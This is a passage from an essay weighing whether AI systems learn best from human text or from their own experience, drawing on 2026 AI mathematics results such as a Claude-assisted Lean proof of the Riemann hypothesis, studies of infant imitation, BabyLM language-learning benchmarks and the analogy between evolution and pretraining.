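The two approaches have also moved closer together. In a July discussion on Lean Zulip (2025), a forum for Lean users, Justin Asher said that research groups used to translate problems into Lean and train on them with search, as AlphaZero did with Go. He said they were now teaching language models to write Lean, which he thought was closer to how people do mathematics.

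### The research results of 2026

In 2026, language models began to solve problems that, unlike olympiad problems, had no known solution. In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, later mathematical work has built on the result. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

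On October 6 OpenAI released 722 math manuscripts generated by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, or about 11 for each published family. The claimed result in one manuscript, called "quasi-Riemann", is that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8.

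Outsiders have checked these manuscripts unevenly. Many come with Lean proofs, but OpenAI says some of the others could contain errors. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says an advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the group has not endorsed them. The second account seems safer to rely on, because reviewing hundreds of research papers takes months.

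A valid proof also doesn't show how the model found it. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one agent answering one prompt, but it did not publish the prompts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that such claims should count as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. The amount of human help matters because a result that took one prompt is much better evidence of the model's own ability than one that took weeks of expert guidance.

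### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, except those at the negative even integers. If it is true, the primes are distributed about as evenly as they can be. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had raised the share of zeros known to satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean.

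Anthropic's rivals and critics did not have to take this on trust. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, after checking four things:

- Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem at the end is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent tools.
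- Several separately written proof checkers accept the proof.

Sutherland (2026) adds in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. Five days after the announcement, researchers at Anthropic used Claude to produce two shorter versions, of about 300,000 and 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the 76,000-line version and found no errors. The proof is very unlikely to be wrong.

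The proof is hard to understand. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, one expert said that Alpöge's explanatory note "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page account of the ideas, but it still has gaps. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to award the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

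Other claims from the same month have had less scrutiny. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, but he describes no independent check.

### Can a system built on text go beyond human knowledge?

The claim that it can't is now false as stated. No human text contained a finished proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and experts didn't think one was close. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay Institute's prize problems by the end of 2026.

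Some of the results fit the narrower claim that such systems can combine human ideas but not invent new ones. Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, noted that the disproof of the unit-distance conjecture used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans". In the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford said that the quasi-Riemann proof uses many things people had toyed with but never put together. But the full Riemann proof looked completely different to him at first glance. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares that proof to Move 37, a move AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol that no strong player expected.

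But a person supplied some of the ideas. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out. Steven Strogatz of Cornell compares Alpöge and Claude to a skilful jockey and a very fast horse in a news report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

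People may also have been close to proving the hypothesis themselves. On the same day, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof of about 900 pages, which he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. His former supervisor considers it credible. If it holds up, people could have proved the hypothesis without AI, and Claude's main contribution was to prove it sooner.

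Until mathematicians understand the proof, nobody can say how new its ideas are. Even so, most great mathematicians would fail a test that required ideas with no basis in earlier human work. The record is strong evidence against the view that starting from human text limits what a system can achieve. It is much weaker evidence against Silver and Sutton's argument that imitation can take a system only so far, because developers had also trained these models with reinforcement learning.

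### Does pretraining alone explain the results?

OpenAI's research results came after it switched to a base model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, so better pretraining probably mattered a lot. But AlphaProof's success rate on Olympiad problems rose from 33% to 58% through search and practice at test time, with no change in pretraining. AlphaGeometry approached gold-medal level in geometry, its only subject, without any human text. The October results depended on hours of reasoning, which models learn to use well largely through RL, and an expert also steered the Riemann proof.

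Lean makes it harder to judge how much pretraining contributes, because with a perfect checker and enough attempts, a base model might find many of the same proofs as its RL-trained version. A developer could measure how much RL added by giving both models the same open problems, computation and checker. If the base model found most of the proofs, Pachocki's view would look much stronger. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published such a test.

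### Mathematics and the empirical world

Sutton's reply to Patel, that mathematics is closer to planning than to learning about the physical world, is right in principle, however these questions turn out. Mathlib's axioms already settle the Riemann hypothesis, and a computer with unlimited time could find the proof by trying every possible Lean file in order of length, but no such search could determine whether a new drug works.

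"Planning" understates what the systems did. There are so many possible proofs that a system has to learn which approaches are promising, and that kind of judgement is useful in science too. Sutton and Silver also gave AlphaProof as an example of learning from experience, and its whole environment was a proof checker. So if Sutton's distinction means that success in mathematics can't vindicate the text route, it can't vindicate the experience route either.

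A comparable result in experimental science would have to answer a question that the literature leaves open. Suppose a common drug fails in a third of patients and nobody knows why. A system would get a budget of, say, 500 laboratory experiments, choose them itself, and revise its ideas when the results were unexpected. It would then predict in which new patients the drug would fail, and independent hospitals would record the prediction before testing it.

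Checking such a result would be much slower and less certain than running Lean for a day. In 2023 researchers in Berkeley reported that their automated laboratory had made 41 new materials in 17 days, but outside chemists who re-examined the data argued that none was new.

The same experiment could compare the two routes by testing three systems. The first would be a text-trained model that only reads the literature, the second a text-trained model that also runs experiments and learns from them, and the third a system that learns from experiments without any human text. The second system's lead over the first would measure how much the experiments add, and its lead over the third would measure how much the human text adds.

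## How children and animals learn, and what that shows

Nobody has built a system that does science by learning from experiments without human text. But animals and babies learn about their world without text, so both sides cite natural intelligence as evidence for their route.

Sutton told Patel that the basic learning processes in animals are prediction and trial and error. An animal notices that one event follows another, or it does something and finds out what happens. Nobody gives it examples of the correct action. "Squirrels don't go to school," he said. He thinks theories of learning shouldn't rest on human schooling, because schooling is an exception. In his view, anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, because language is only a "small veneer on the surface".

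In response, Patel cited Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist who studies how cultures evolve. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat so that it is safe to eat, and no individual could work them all out. Henrich argues that each generation copies its elders and makes small changes, so knowledge builds up over time. Sutton agreed, but said that copying is still a small addition to prediction and trial and error. They disagree mainly about how much copying matters.

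Sutton's claim about animals is too strong as he states it. A young zebra finch memorises an adult's song and then practises for weeks until its own song matches, so it learns from an example of correct behaviour. But the example supplies only the sound, and the bird has to discover which muscle movements produce it. Sutton says babies likewise get no targets for how to move their eyes or make sounds. A text predictor has an easier job because it reads and writes the same tokens. Baker's team faced the harder problem with its Minecraft videos, which didn't show the players' key presses. So animals do imitate, but their examples rarely contain the actions they need to copy, as pretraining text does.

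### Whether newborns imitate

If people imitate from birth, copying is a more basic part of human learning than Sutton allows. Many psychologists came to believe that newborns do imitate after Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore published their experiments in 1977. *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* describes one experiment with infants 12 to 17 days old. An adult showed a blank face for 90 seconds, then made one of three gestures, such as sticking out the tongue, four times in 15 seconds. The infant had 20 seconds to respond. Six students who didn't know which gesture the infant had seen then watched a video of the response and ranked the three gestures from most to least likely to be the one the infant was imitating. Meltzoff and Moore concluded that newborns copy faces.

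*Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans* (Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues, 2016) describes a much larger test, with 106 infants at one, three, six and nine weeks of age. The researchers presented each infant with nine gestures and sounds, plus two moving objects. Earlier studies often compared an infant's response to a gesture with its response to only one other gesture, but this study used ten comparisons.

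The extra comparisons changed the result. At one week and nine weeks, infants stuck out their tongues more often at an adult doing the same than at one opening her mouth, which on its own looks like imitation. But when the researchers used a happy face as the comparison, the difference was not significant at any age. In 14 of the 36 combinations of nine gestures and four ages, infants made the matching gesture significantly more often than in at least one of the ten comparisons, but they never did so in all ten.

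Meltzoff and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the infants had copied tongue movements after all. *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* adds that most studies without an effect tested infants more than a week old. Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, in *Does neonatal imitation exist?*, pooled 336 results from 26 papers and found a fairly large average effect, about two thirds of a standard deviation. None of 13 differences in method explained why the results varied so much, but the researchers' institution did. Some laboratories may be doing something right that nobody has identified, or researchers may have had too much freedom in choosing what to measure and report.

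Oostenbroek and colleagues suggest that imitation may not begin until around six to eight months. If so, Sutton is right about the first half-year of life, and children learn from their own experience for months before they copy anyone, which is the opposite order to language models. But a machine may not need to follow the children's order, because a baby has to gain some control of its body before it can copy a movement, and a language model has no body to control.

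### Trying things and copying people

Babies learn a lot by trying things. In 2012 Karen Adolph and colleagues reported that toddlers at play averaged about 2,400 steps and 17 falls an hour. Nobody can give a toddler the muscle commands for walking, so this is practice in Sutton's sense. Infants also choose what to investigate, which is about as close as human development comes to a learner setting its own problems. In a 2015 study, Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed 11-month-olds a toy that seemed to pass through a solid wall or to float in the air. Infants who saw it pass through the wall tended to bang it on the table, and those who saw it float tended to drop it, as if testing the property that had surprised them.

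Older children also copy more faithfully than apes do. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children of three and four how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. The demonstrator first poked the stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing useful, and then used it to reach the reward through another opening. Both species copied both steps when the box was opaque. When it was transparent, so that the first step was visibly pointless, the chimpanzees tended to skip that step but the children still copied it. Davis and colleagues describe this as typical, since apes tend to reproduce the result of an action rather than the exact movements.

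The chimpanzees solved that puzzle more efficiently, but Henrich's best-known example shows how the children's habit of copying can be useful. Bitter cassava, a staple food in parts of the Amazon, contains chemicals that release cyanide. People there scrape, grate, wash and boil it, and leave part of it to stand for days. A cook who skipped most of these steps could still remove the bitter taste and would probably feel fine after dinner, but her family might slowly fall ill over the following years. Trial and error works badly when the illness comes so late and has so many other possible causes, whereas a child who copies every step stays healthy without knowing why.

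Communities presumably arrived at the method over many generations, by varying their cooking and keeping what worked. Henrich's theory therefore supports both the text route and the experience route. Text can pass on what no individual could discover, but it is only a partial record of other people's trial and error, which originally produced the knowledge.

How thin the "veneer" is depends on what one wants to build. Most human intellectual work relies on knowledge learned from other people, and a squirrel can do none of it. But squirrels are much better than most robots at getting around a tree. Sutton connects this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are easy for animals are often hard for machines, and the reverse. Patel's example is that all mammals keep learning throughout their lives, which current models don't, while the models solve mathematical problems that almost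 no animal could. Language models have thus acquired much of the veneer without the animal abilities beneath it, which counts against Sutton's view that AI researchers should understand the squirrel first.

### How many words a child needs

Children need far fewer words than language models to learn language, though estimates of how many they hear vary. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) uses a range of 2 to 7 million words a year. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant*, put the total at about 50 million by age five, an average of about 10 million a year.

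| Learner | Amount of language |
|---|---|
| Child by age ten, lower estimates | 20 to 70 million words |
| Child by age ten, at the faster rate | about 100 million words |
| Chinchilla, a 2022 model from DeepMind | 1.4 trillion words |
| Qwen3, from 2025 | 36 trillion tokens |

Qwen3 was therefore trained on between 360,000 and 1.8 million tokens for each word that a ten-year-old has heard. The comparison is a little unfair, because Qwen3 also learned programming, medicine and many languages. A better test is to train a model on only as much language as a child gets and see what it learns.

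The BabyLM Challenge, an annual research contest, limits training data in its main tracks to 10 million or 100 million words, and currently lets entrants go over their data up to ten times. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first round. The usual grammar test is BLiMP, which has 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The dogs near the gate bark" and "The dogs near the gate barks". A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

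Bazin and colleagues compared the best models from several rounds of the contest and from related studies. GPT-BERT led, scoring 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual adults score around 90%. The 2026 round had not improved on this by early May, when it was still under way and the best posted English score was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

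These averages include some basic failures. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A learner that moved the first one would produce "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Models trained on transcripts of conversations with children did not reliably follow the correct rule. On another test, models trained on up to 50 million words did hardly better than chance at forming questions. Bazin and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from training on speech to children instead of text such as Wikipedia. They think this suggests that children and language models learn in different ways.

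Grammar is also only part of what a child learns. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries matched a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP, a test of grammar, but none reached human level on GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding. The models also could not reliably learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt. The report cites earlier work in which the mechanism for this appeared only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Children can learn a new game from a couple of demonstrations after hearing a small fraction of that, so this ability must come largely from something other than the amount of language they hear.

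The third round tested one candidate, interaction. In one setup, a small model continued a passage, a larger model corrected the result, and the small model learned to prefer the correction. It scored 37.3 overall, compared with 36.2 for a model with the same GPT-2 design trained only to predict text. GPT-BERT, a better design, reached 43.5 by prediction alone. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that learning from a teacher is not yet as effective as ordinary pretraining. Pictures haven't helped much either, as the only entry trained on text and images in that round scored below both of the organisers' own models. But children get much richer experience than chatbot conversations and captioned photographs, so these results are weak evidence about what such experience would add.

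### Evolution as a kind of pretraining

Children may need so little data because evolution did much of the learning beforehand. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that most animal behaviour comes from wiring largely specified by the genome, rather than from clever learning during the animal's life. Karpathy's *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) applies this argument to Sutton's position. A baby zebra runs within minutes of birth, which it could not do if it had started with random muscle movements and waited for rewards. Developers can't rerun evolution, but they can pretrain a model on the internet, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution". On this view, a network with random weights starts with much less than a newborn animal, and pretraining supplies part of what is missing.

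The usual reply is that a genome is far too small to hold what pretraining puts into a model. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, each of which can be one of four, so it contains at most

3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits

or about 775 megabytes. The brain has something like 100 trillion connections, which leaves one bit for every 16,000 of them. A language model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up more than 2,500 times as much space as the genome. The genome also can't contain English or chemistry, since both are far too recent, and a baby can grow up speaking any language.

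The genome is too small to store a large body of facts, but it could still make learning much easier. A few hundred megabytes is plenty for a good learning algorithm, a rough plan of the brain, some instincts and the drives that determine what feels rewarding. AlphaZero reached superhuman play from a much shorter starting program.

The comparison also depends on which part of AI development evolution resembles. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* distinguishes an outer algorithm from the inner algorithm it edits. For a program that learns to play Pac-Man, the outer algorithm is the training procedure and the inner one plays the game. For the brain, the outer algorithm is natural selection and the inner one is whatever the brain does. But the brain's algorithm keeps learning for a lifetime, while the trained Pac-Man player only plays. Evolution's closest counterpart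 may therefore be the researchers who design learning algorithms, not the pretraining that gives a network its knowledge.

Whether evolution mostly supplied knowledge or a better learning algorithm, a newborn isn't a good precedent for training a network from random weights with today's methods. If it was mostly knowledge, the experience route needs another source of that knowledge, which is again the problem of finding a useful starting policy. If it was mostly a better learning algorithm, somebody still has to find one, as Sutton accepts. Pretraining on text isn't much like evolution in either case, because it mostly provides culture.

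### From children to machines

Children can become generally intelligent with under 100 million words, and people had no written text until about 5,000 years ago. Intelligence as such therefore can't require trillions of words, though it may still require other people. In Nicaragua, deaf children who had no shared language came together in new schools from the late 1970s and created a full sign language within a generation. They needed very little input from adults, but they had human brains and one another. They were also inventing a language, and could not have worked out an existing one such as Spanish in the same way.

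This evidence does not show that a machine would be quicker to build if it learned as a child does. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need more than 10,000 years to get through Chinchilla's training data. Evolution therefore could not have favoured brains that learn from that much text, but a computer can process it in months. A child gets years of rich physical experience simply by living, but this could easily be the most expensive way to train a machine, because a developer has to buy every robot and wait for each physical trial to finish.

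Being able to learn from little data is a decisive advantage when little data exists. A doctor can learn something useful from the first five patients with a new disease, long before anyone has written enough about it to train a model.
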